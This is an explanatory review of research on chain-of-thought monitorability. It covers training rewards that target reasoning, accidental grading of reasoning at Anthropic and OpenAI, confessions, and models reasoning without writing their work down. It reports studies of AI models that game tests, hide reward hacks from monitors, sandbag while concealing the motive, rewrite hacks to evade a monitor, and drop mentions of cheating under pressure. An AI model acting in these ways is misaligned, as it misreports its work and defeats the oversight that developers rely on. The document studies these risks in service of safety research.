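Length doesn't explain the coding result. A model rewarded for writing more reached the same average length, but the monitor caught only 4% of its hacks. In one problem, the function had to convert degrees to radians. The original model gave the correct formula in its reasoning, but its code returned stored values for 90 and 60 degrees. A repaired model wrote the same kind of code, but wrote in its reasoning that the function would return nothing for other inputs "since we are only handling these specific cases".

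The researchers also swapped chains of thought between the models. The original coding model wrote fully correct programs 12% of the time after its own reasoning and 48% of the time when given a repaired model's reasoning, the same rate as the repaired model. The improvement in behaviour therefore came through the chains of thought, mostly from replacing the old reasoning with new reasoning.

The repairs were incomplete. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining hacks. The support agent's results come from two runs that differed widely, and its average rate of denial was 14% before rising again late in training. The limit on divergence keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, even when that behaviour is bad. Removing it eliminated the agent's denials, but on the coding task, removing the limit cut the share of fully correct programs to 21% and raised false alarms to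 20%.

### Models that nobody had degraded

The method also helped an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75% on HarmBench, from 68% to 73% on StrongREJECT and from 65% to 70% on SORRY-Bench. A simple classifier reading the model's activations also improved, and the chains of thought became slightly shorter. On StrongREJECT, though, the lower of the scores for the safe and unsafe classes fell for both the monitor and the classifier.

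There is weaker evidence that the reasoning came to influence the answer more. Anwar and colleagues measured the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On ethical judgements, this share rose from 15% to 18%, or from 24% to 32% when the prompt hinted at an answer. The margins of error overlap heavily, and the chains of thought had roughly doubled in length, which makes them more likely to contain such a passage.

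### Predicting an output without causing it

A language model's output depends only on the text before it, so if replacing one chain of thought with another changes the output's probability, the chain of thought as a whole affects the output. The reasons stated in it may still have no effect. For example, the first sentence could settle the output, and the rest could describe a decision already made. That description would help a reader predict the output even though it didn't cause it.

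Anwar and colleagues measured the chain of thought's causal influence on the output by cutting it short at several points, forcing an answer, and recording how much the probabilities of the possible outcomes changed. The average effect grew nearly threefold in the support agent and sixfold in the coding model. A judge also found that the coding model's program agreed with its reasoning in 79% of cases, up from 7%.

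On the harmful requests, this measure of influence did not rise, but fewer traces misled the reader. On HarmBench, among partial traces that led to a safe answer, the share announcing a plan to comply fell from 69% to 24%. A trace that announces a refusal is useful to a monitor even if the model would have refused without it. The drop in misleading traces therefore fits the definition of monitorability better than that of faithfulness, though the researchers cautiously count it as greater faithfulness.

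An explanation also adds little information about an output that the prompt already determines. When Anthropic's model chose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, admitting that it used the hint would have made that choice barely more predictable.

The information may also concern the wrong thing. Let $A$ be the property a monitor looks for, such as whether the code is hard-coded. If $A$ depends only on the prompt and output, the total splits into

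$$I(Z; Y \mid X) = I(Z; A \mid X) + I(Z; Y \mid X, A).$$

The last term covers everything else about the output, including variable names, and training could raise the total through this term alone. In the earlier paper that introduced this reward, Anwar and colleagues proved that reading the chain of thought can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Z; A \mid X)}$, where the information $I$ is measured in natural-log units. With 0.02 units of relevant information, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Information about the output is therefore necessary for monitoring but doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work.

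The model's own probabilities determine the reward, so a code that only the model could decode would also count as informative. The limit on divergence discourages such codes but doesn't rule them out. A simpler way to earn the reward is to copy the answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues found copying in 35% of the repaired coding model's traces, but deleting the copies lowered the share of hacks caught only from 37% to 36%. They also scored traces containing only the final answer, which earned slightly more than the model's real reasoning (0.103 against 0.100 per output token). Reasoning with the answer appended earned the most, at 0.105. These differences are small, so the reward gives a model little incentive either to copy the answer or to reason.

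Telling a model about the reward makes it more likely to copy the answer into its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b with a prompt saying that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% of traces contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to exploit the reward. That conclusion seems too favourable given the increase in copying, although the traces remained readable and fairly complete.

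### Training a model to name what influenced it

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a narrower aim. They trained models to state in the chain of thought what part an addition to the prompt played in the answer. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in this addition, which could be a relevant fact, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly or an incentive to deceive. They then trained three models separately with each of three methods.

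- In supervised fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model received private guidance to explain how it used or rejected the addition. The student imitated the resulting reasoning and answers without seeing the guidance.
- In self-distillation, the student wrote its own responses, and the frozen copy, with and without the guidance, supplied target probabilities for each token. Only the reasoning tokens entered the loss.
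- In reinforcement learning, a judge model checked the answer and the reasoning in separate calls. A response earned 4 points if the answer showed the targeted behaviour and the reasoning attributed it to the addition, −2 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The update acted on both reasoning and answer.

On the deception tasks, the reinforcement-learning reward gives a model 4 points for deceiving openly and none for ignoring the incentive to deceive. This is worrying because it can make deception easier to monitor without making the model more honest. In one example, a product manager must choose the main selling point of an app that secretly collects user data. The original model rejected the deception in its reasoning but advertised privacy in its answer anyway. After reinforcement learning, it gave the same kind of answer and reasoned that the instruction "overrides the ethical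 implications of the deception".

To measure success, Fu and colleagues had to separate behaviour that the addition caused from behaviour that would have occurred without it. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the rates of the behaviour with and without the addition. At least a fraction $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$ of the cases seen with the addition were caused by it. If a monitor flags a fraction $T$ of all those cases, its detection rate $r$ on the caused ones satisfies

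$$\max\left(0, \frac{T + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{T}{R}\right).$$

For example, if the behaviour occurs 80% of the time with the addition and 40% without it, then $R = 0.5$. A monitor that flags 70% of the cases where the behaviour occurs with the addition may have caught anywhere from 40% to 100% of those the addition caused. Earlier evaluations reported only the upper bound.

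The researchers multiplied each bound by the monitor's accuracy on cases without the behaviour. This adapts a score from *Monitoring Monitorability* that multiplies the true positive and true negative rates. They tested three monitors on twelve tasks from a separate benchmark. The table gives the stricter score, which uses the lower bound, averaged here over the monitors.

| Model | Score before training | Gain, fine-tuning | Gain, reinforcement learning | Gain, self-distillation |
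| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.6 | +4.8 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 37.5 | +8.4 | +15.7 | +4.5 |

The upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the stricter score rose in 26. Some gains were tiny, and results varied considerably between tasks. On one task, the upper-bound score rose 12 points while the stricter one fell 6. The methods also differed in their data and amount of tuning, so the results can't establish which is best. The gains under self-distillation do show that a loss on the reasoning tokens alone can make these influences easier to detect. Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to hide their reasoning.

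### Whether one kind of faithfulness brings the others

Both groups trained for one property and hoped for a broader benefit. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested how much training on one measure of faithfulness affects others. Their framework, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought per question and scores them on one measure. It trains the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, then evaluates the trained model on the other measures.

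The measures are either contextual or parametric. Contextual measures mostly alter the text, for example by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it, replacing it with dots or adding a mistake, and test how this affects the answer. Parametric measures alter the weights to make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step, then test whether its answer changes.

In three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, training for a contextual measure improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases. Training for parametric faithfulness improved contextual measures in 47 of 55. Training for one of the four contextual (text-altering) measures improved the others less reliably, in 96 of 144 cases. These counts record only the direction of change, so about half would be positive by chance, and many of the changes were small.

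Some measures seem to conflict. Training a model to react to an inserted mistake made it score worse on the paraphrasing measure in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this measure rewards stable answers, while the others reward sensitivity to changes in the text. They point out that no gold standard exists for faithfulness, so agreement between measures can't prove that any of them is right.

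This limits what Anwar and colleagues can show by cutting traces short, because that test resembles only one of these measures. FaithMATE also leaves out tests of whether a model admits to using a hint, which are the closest to Fu and colleagues' aim.

### Whether the trained trace can still serve as evidence

Developers read the chain of thought partly to check whether other training has worked, and training it directly might make that check less reliable. Anwar and colleagues reply that their objective uses no behavioural labels or monitor feedback, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. This is an advantage over rewarding how the reasoning sounds, because a model can't earn the reward just by sounding honest. The argument doesn't apply to Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, where a judge reads the reasoning, although they did evaluate the results with other monitors.

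The chain of thought can also become less trustworthy when training doesn't target it. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues found that monitors became much less accurate on a maths task and a theorem-translation task when the model trained on the task reward alone. Adding a penalty from a monitor reduced accuracy further. Adding the mutual-information reward as well kept accuracy high, and on the coding and maths tasks the result was close to that of a reward based on correct labels. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for predicting which rewards damage the chain of thought, motivated by the observation that reasoning has stayed legible under some training pressures and not others.

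Still, training without a monitor addresses only part of the worry, because high mutual information is no longer independent evidence once the model has been trained to increase it. Anwar and colleagues used held-out unit tests, activations and shortened traces as checks that played no part in training. They also tested whether the compressed model had become better at controlling its reasoning when instructed to, since that ability could help it hide things. They found no meaningful increase after adjusting for length.

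None of these checks tested a model that was actively trying to evade them after the repair. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the gains might not survive further training or deliberate evasion. A direct test would remove the mutual-information reward, put the repaired coding model back under the monitor pressure that had degraded it, and measure how long its reasoning continued to reveal the hacks.

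## Choosing a target and keeping the two apart

Anwar and colleagues could judge their repaired models because they had kept some checks out of training. Developers of large models often want the chain of thought to serve as such a check on everything else they train. They must then decide what each grader may read and which tokens its score may update. These decisions are separate because a score based only on the answer normally updates the reasoning tokens too.

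### How DeepSeek-R1 divides its rewards

DeepSeek-AI decided separately for each reward what the grader would read. *DeepSeek-R1* describes five of them.

| Reward | Prompts | What the grader reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Maths, code and logic | Final answer or test results |
| Format | All | The tags around the reasoning |
| Helpfulness | General prompts in the helpfulness set | Final summary |
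| Harmlessness | General prompts in the safety set | Reasoning and summary |
| Language consistency | All | Chain of thought |

The helpfulness grader learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared. The safety grader learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. On a safety prompt, R1 can lose reward for what it writes in its chain of thought, even if the summary is a flawless refusal.

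DeepSeek-AI wanted to catch harmful content in the model's reasoning. That makes sense for a model with public weights, since anyone who runs it can read the reasoning. But the reward discourages harmful-sounding thoughts on the prompts where they would be most useful for monitoring.

DeepSeek-AI used the helpfulness and safety graders only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on such scores could lead to reward hacking. This also limited how long the safety grader could shape the reasoning.

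### Why OpenAI left o1's reasoning unshaped

OpenAI made the opposite choice for o1, its first reasoning model. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains that the company might one day want to read the chain of thought for signs that the model is manipulating a user. This requires the model to be free to write what it thinks, so OpenAI said it could not train the reasoning to comply with policies or please users. OpenAI stated that this argument assumes the reasoning is faithful and legible.

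OpenAI also decided not to show users the raw reasoning, because it didn't want them to see unaligned text. It cited user experience and competitive advantage too. Hiding the reasoning also makes the first decision easier to keep. Korbak and colleagues warn that if users can read the chain of thought, a company may face legal and reputational pressure to make it look safe.

OpenAI's promise is best understood as a limit on what the company rewards, because the same announcement says that OpenAI taught the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. The method, deliberative alignment, shapes the reasoning by imitation and hides it from the grader.

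### A separate reward for admitting mistakes

A developer who wants honest reports of misbehaviour can ask for them separately from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a "confession" after its answer when a system message requests one. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone.

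With $c$ for the confession, $C$ for its score and $b_c$ for that score's baseline, the update has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(z, y \mid x) + (C - b_c)\,\nabla \log \pi(c \mid x, z, y)\big].$$

The honesty score $C$ trains only the confession, and the confession doesn't affect the reward $R$ for the answer. The training deliberately avoids using the gradient of $R + C$, because the honesty score would then also update the answer, and the model could learn to give answers that are easy to confess to.

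Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might confess honestly even if it can fool both the grader that scores its answers and the judge that scores its confessions. Suppose a genuine solution to a hard coding problem passes 10% of the time, while a hack fools the grader 50% of the time, so the model learns to hack. A false confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time, but it is easy for the model to point to the line of code that cheats and for the judge to verify it. If the judge accepts the honest confession more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward than lying.

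Keeping the rewards separate gives the model a reason to admit the hack in this example. If the judge accepts an honest confession 90% of the time, hacking and admitting it earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 on average, while hacking and denying it earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. If an admission also cancelled the reward for the hack, admitting would earn only 0.9, so the model would do better to deny it.

OpenAI tested the idea by training against a judge that was bad at counting words. When asked for a letter with sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge accepted these false counts. The judge graded the answers less accurately as training went on. The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge scored them, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

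Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure appears to count all responses, so it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says most of these failures came from genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions.

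In a follow-up with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that the model became much more likely to say that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. One exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), where the model often admitted to giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a threshold that would block its deployment. That omission matters because the motive distinguishes sandbagging from an ordinary mistake.

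Confessions can't fully replace the chain of thought. In many of OpenAI's monitorability tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, although some of those tests check whether a hint influenced the model, not whether it did something wrong. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer its questions honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. But confessions worked even when the model answered without any chain of thought, so they would remain useful if future models reasoned less legibly. Confessions report misbehaviour without preventing it, and OpenAI has tested them only with a fairly small amount of training.

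### When the grader reads the reasoning by mistake

Anthropic also had a policy of not training on the reasoning. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that reports the model's tests and training, to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company again tried to avoid directly influencing the reasoning during reinforcement learning, but that a technical error let the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes were mostly late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

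Two months later, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The code that computes rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The error also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose system card had reported the smaller error but missed this one.

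Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises the company for letting this happen again after finding the first error. It also mentions an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to keep graders from seeing the reasoning. Redwood worries mainly about the future, because a company that can't reliably carry out its own training plan can't fully trust its safety tests either, and such mistakes will become harder to catch as AI systems do more of the development work.

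Redwood Research substantially qualified its criticism. It praised Anthropic for disclosing the errors and noted that the company's risk assessment does not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought. It therefore didn't treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It also praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. OpenAI later disclosed that it too had accidentally graded chains of thought, which Redwood assessed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

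It is unclear how much the exposure changed Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning also went to preference models, which score responses on their overall quality. One commenter on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that the exposure should have had no effect, because a program that checks whether an office task is finished would not use the model's reasoning. That would be true of a purely mechanical check, but another commenter pointed out that a preference model could easily give a lower score for a stated intention to cheat, even if it was instructed to judge only whether the task was complete.

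Some of Claude's behaviour did change around this time. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Anthropic suggested two possible causes, that the model had learned from the reasoning of earlier models and that it sometimes wrote out its thinking in the visible answer. The larger error, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed, is a third possible cause. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which cause was responsible.

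Later models offer a slightly better comparison. According to a commenter who cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the exposure affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, but the rate at which the model evaded the SHADE-Arena monitor did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that the exposure had little effect, but the same result would be expected if Opus 4.8 had inherited its reasoning habits from models that the error had affected.

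Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude puts less of its reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that the accidents aren't the main reason. He thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, so training on answers also affects how it thinks.

### Leaks that remain when the grader is blind

Even when the grader never receives the chain of thought, training can put pressure on it because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. Developers can also let information from the reasoning into training in other ways.

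Human raters can put indirect training pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues note that seeing the reasoning may affect how people rate answers. A reward model trained on those ratings inherits the effect, even if it is later given only answers. For example, raters who see a suspicious plan may mark down the answer that follows it, and the reward model then learns to give lower scores to answers with features that tend to accompany such plans. This puts weaker pressure on the reasoning than a grader that read it would, but checking the reward model's inputs wouldn't reveal it.

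Developers also train models on text that earlier models wrote. Anthropic starts each new Claude model by fine-tuning it on reasoning from earlier ones. According to a footnote in its risk update, this lineage goes back to models whose training gave them some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer had that incentive directly, but they could still imitate its effects. Anthropic also filtered some of the fine-tuning data for Mythos Preview with tools that could read the reasoning, which, as in the hacking experiment, changes which chains of thought the next model imitates. Redwood Research considers it plausible that inheritance and spillover each matter more than a small amount of accidental grading, and warns against focusing too narrowly on the accidental grading.

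The last route is through the developer's own decisions. Suppose a company trains 100 candidate models, 20 of which cheat on tests, and the cheating is visible in the reasoning of 10 of those 20. Discarding those 10 lowers the share of cheaters from 20% to 11% (10 of 90), but reading the chain of thought can no longer identify the cheaters that remain. Korbak and colleagues describe a milder version of this effect: developers who use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in training environments put evolutionary pressure on it over many runs.

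Anthropic says it doesn't train directly against its monitors, but does act on what they find. When it finds a problem, it builds a simple, fixed test that reproduces the problem and uses that test to develop a remedy. It draws the training data for the remedy from a third set of situations and doesn't use the original monitors in the process. For example, after early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive shortcuts during internal use, Anthropic added training environments that rewarded only avoiding such behaviour. Rewarding the model for finishing the task as well might have taught it to take the same shortcuts less visibly.

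An experiment with Mythos Preview suggests why Anthropic does not train against its monitors. The company took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell, but every hack still triggered a severe warning. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model rewrote about 40% of the hacks so that they no longer triggered one. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train against the monitor, but the test would be more realistic for a company that did.

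### One character or two

The main reason to leave the chain of thought alone is to keep it informative. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising "bad thoughts" taught models to hide their intent, while most of the misbehaviour continued. A developer who accepts this might still shape the reasoning if this made the model itself much better.

Rauno's *If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness* (2026) describes one way this could happen. It starts from the blogger nostalgebraist's observation that Claude's chains of thought read as if the assistant itself were thinking, while those of OpenAI's models read more like notes by a detached planner working out what the assistant should say.

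The argument then relies on a view like Turner's, that training reinforces the reasons for an action. Suppose a model is rewarded for refusing to deceive a customer. If it reasoned "I don't want to mislead this person", the reward strengthens that motive. If it reasoned "the assistant is supposed to refuse here", the reward strengthens its ability to predict what good behaviour looks like. The first model might behave well when nobody has specified the right answer, while the second would have to guess what people expect.

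If this is correct, a company that relies on giving its models a good character would want the same character in both the chain of thought and the output. Rauno sees only two ways to ensure that, both of which optimise the chain of thought. The company could reward reasoning that sounds like the assistant, or fine-tune the model into a very strong habit of writing that way. Rauno recommends neither, but predicts that companies that value character more than monitorability will have an incentive to do one of them.

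Rauno put the idea to some OpenAI staff, who didn't think consistency was necessary. They pointed out that GPT models have a fairly robust character even though a detached planner predicts it. Rauno replied that Claude's character seems even more robust, possibly in part because its reasoning sounds more like the assistant. Rauno added that future models will need much more robust characters than current models have.

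Neither side has strong evidence. The companies differ in much more than the voice their models reason in, as Rauno partly concedes, so comparing their models can't isolate the effect of that voice. The premise about motives is also uncertain, since the cheese experiment supports it only in a small, artificial setting. For a useful test, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same answers, one with reasoning in the assistant's voice and the other with reasoning in a planner's voice. They could then compare how the copies behave in unfamiliar situations and how often a monitor catches them when they misbehave.

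A developer could try to avoid the dilemma by training the character only on answers, without any chain of thought, and hoping that it also appears in the reasoning. Rauno doubts that it would, because OpenAI probably does something similar and its models' reasoning shows little of the assistant's character. If the character did appear there, that would be a sign that it had taken hold. But the reasoning would then differ greatly from what outcome rewards alone produce, so the developer would have to worry about the same loss of information as if it had trained the reasoning directly.

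Some ways of training a model's character conflict less with monitorability than others. A model trained to reason in the first person can still state a bad intention. Rewarding it for sounding like a good assistant is riskier, because a good assistant wouldn't state such an intention. A developer who wants a consistent character therefore has some reason to train the model to imitate varied examples, including ones where it admits to a mistake or a temptation, rather than use a grader that judges how its reasoning sounds.

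### What a developer can check

A developer can check whether the training code implements the chosen target. In fine-tuning, the first thing to check is the mask $m_t$. The developer can print some training examples with each token's loss weight and look closely at the boundaries, such as the tags around an empty reasoning block, where a missing mask led Qwen3-8B to stop reasoning. An automated test can replace the target tokens at the masked positions with random ones while leaving the model's input unchanged. If the loss changes, the mask is wrong. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent check is to see which tokens each reward multiplies. This is especially important for confessions.

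The grader's inputs are the next thing to inspect. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If a share $\epsilon$ of episodes exposes the reasoning, an audit of $n$ random episodes finds at least one exposed episode with probability

$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

With 100 samples, the chance of catching an error that affects 8% of episodes is over 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only 1%, and the developer would need about 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%. Sampling from each environment separately is more efficient, because a single sample is enough to expose an environment that always leaks. Redwood Research also suggests paying particular attention to the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

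Redwood's second suggestion is to change the chain of thought in a finished episode, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes. This check can run automatically on many episodes. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that building a process to reliably catch such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks of work. One commenter compared it to the automated tests that software companies run before every release. Such a test could place a unique string in the reasoning and stop the run if the string reached a grader.

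Once a leak has happened, its effect is much harder to measure. A developer can compare scores from a grader that was given the reasoning with scores from one that wasn't, but language-model graders are noisy. In Redwood's example, if two blind graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that access to the reasoning changes 1% of scores.

Even a small effect of the reasoning on the reward can matter because training runs are so large. Suppose the standard deviation of that effect is a ten-thousandth of the reward's total standard deviation. Redwood Research estimates that training on $N$ episodes would then change the reasoning about as much as training on $N/10{,}000$ episodes in which the reasoning fully determines the reward. A run of 100 million episodes would be equivalent to 10,000 such episodes. Redwood bases this linear scaling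 on simple policy-gradient theory, without strong experimental support.

The traces can show larger changes. Before and after each stage of training, a developer can record how often the model reasons at all, how long and in what language it reasons, and how often it mentions a hint that changed its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced evaluations for tracking how much a monitor learns from the reasoning. OpenAI has also measured how well models can control their chains of thought when told that someone is monitoring them. The models struggled, especially when they had to reason for longer, but larger models did better. If this ability increased, developers would have reason to trust the other statistics less.

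Anthropic used a different check for hidden codes in Opus 4.6's reasoning. It fine-tuned one copy of the base model on 11,000 of Opus 4.6's maths traces, and another on paraphrases of the same traces. Paraphrasing would mostly have removed a code that depended on exact wording or punctuation. The two copies did about equally well on competition maths, so most of the information the model used was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. The test covered only maths, and it can't detect an intention that the model never wrote down.

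Rare statements are the hardest to track. If a model mentions a troubling goal in 0.1% of its responses and training halves that rate, a developer would need roughly 24,000 responses from before training and another 24,000 from after to see a difference of two standard errors. Most evaluations are much smaller. Redwood Research worries about this case in particular, because a model could stop mentioning such goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.

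Korbak and colleagues suggest that if the statistics get worse, the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint. This also selects on the reasoning, so the criterion matters. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest alarming thoughts favours reasoning that looks innocent. To favour informative reasoning, the developer can instead choose the checkpoint whose reasoning best predicts its behaviour.

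## What neither target reaches

The chain of thought and the visible output are both text, so training on either one shapes the model's internal computation only as far as it affects the text. Different computations can produce the same text, and a score based only on the text can't favour one of them over another. The same limit applies when a developer picks the checkpoint with the most informative reasoning, because that choice also depends on what the model writes.

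### Same text, different computation

Suppose a developer trains two models to list the vowels in a word in their chain of thought and then count them. By chance, every training word alternates consonants and vowels, starting with a consonant. One model learns to find the vowels, while the other learns to take every second letter.

| Word | Model that finds vowels | Model that takes every second letter |
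| --- | --- | --- |
| banana (in training) | a, a, a: 3 | a, a, a: 3 |
| lemon (in training) | e, o: 2 | e, o: 2 |
| street (new) | e, e: 2 | t, e, t: 3 |
| audio (new) | a, u, i, o: 4 | u, i: 2 |

Let $D$ be the set of training prompts and $R(x, z, y)$ any reward that depends on the text. The average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{z,\,y} \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\, R(x, z, y).$$

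The weights $\theta$ affect the average reward and the fine-tuning loss only through the probabilities the model gives to texts. Two models that give every text the same probability on every training prompt therefore have the same fine-tuning loss and the same average reward, whether $R$ scores the answer, the steps or both. Which of the two a developer gets depends on the starting weights and on which rule the network learns more easily. Once a model earns the full reward every time, the reward no longer favors any change to its weights.

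More varied training data helps in proportion to the share of words that break the pattern. If that share is $\epsilon$ and the second model fails on all of those words, its average reward is lower by $\epsilon$. For one word in a thousand, the difference is 0.001, even if most of the words the model is given after training break the pattern.

Training does adjust the activations, but only in response to their effect on the text. For an activation $h$, the chain rule gives the part of the gradient that passes through it:

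$$\frac{\partial \log \pi}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}.$$

If a small change in $h$ would not alter the probability of any token in training, the first factor is zero and this part vanishes. For instance, a model could represent that someone is testing it without that representation affecting anything it writes in training. Other updates might still change the representation, because the same weights are used in many computations.

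The detailed trace in the vowel example has one advantage, which is that a reader can see what went wrong when the second model lists "t, e, t" for "street". If the model had written only "count the vowels" and answered 3, the reader would have seen a sensible plan and a wrong number. This advantage lasts only if the model keeps writing down its intermediate results.

Training can also remove this help while the behaviour continues. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the chain of thought. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.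 In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions. The run did not produce a model that Google released.

### What models can do without writing

The more a model can do without a chain of thought, the less of its work a reader can count on seeing. Researchers measure this ability by making a model answer immediately and testing how hard a problem it can solve.

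OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), written by a team that includes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, looked for what increases it. The team found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes to the architecture help too. A base model is a model that has finished its initial training on bulk text but has had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts new text. For tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

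$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens.

A likely reason for the link is that ordinary text often gives results without showing the working. To predict the end of "17 × 24 = 408", a model has to multiply before it writes the first digit of the answer. Raising the probability of that answer from 1% to 50% lowers the loss on it by $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. Initial training therefore directly rewards calculation in the activations. This happens before the model has a chain of thought, so a developer can't influence it by later keeping every grader away from the reasoning.

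Developers also want lower perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training better predictors on very large amounts of text. He published OpenAI's perplexity measurements, hoping developers would use the metric for shared safety standards. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for the same link and wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without writing out their reasoning. If the link holds, developers can't easily avoid this loss of monitorability by choosing a better supervision target, because the loss comes with making their models better in general.

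The best figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model it had tested earlier reached about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the model takes.

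Ward, Gould and Woodruff had estimated that this kind of ability doubles roughly every year. At that rate, going from six minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. The two measures may not be comparable, but the jump is large enough to suggest that OpenAI's Astra departed from the earlier trend. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

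A model that can work silently may still write its reasoning down, and OpenAI's researchers describe the ability to work silently as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. For Astra, however, direct measurements agree with the proxy. In the model card, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than previous models. It was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so its shorter outputs probably don't fully explain the gap. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called the trend deeply worrying because chain-of-thought monitoring currently has no good substitute.

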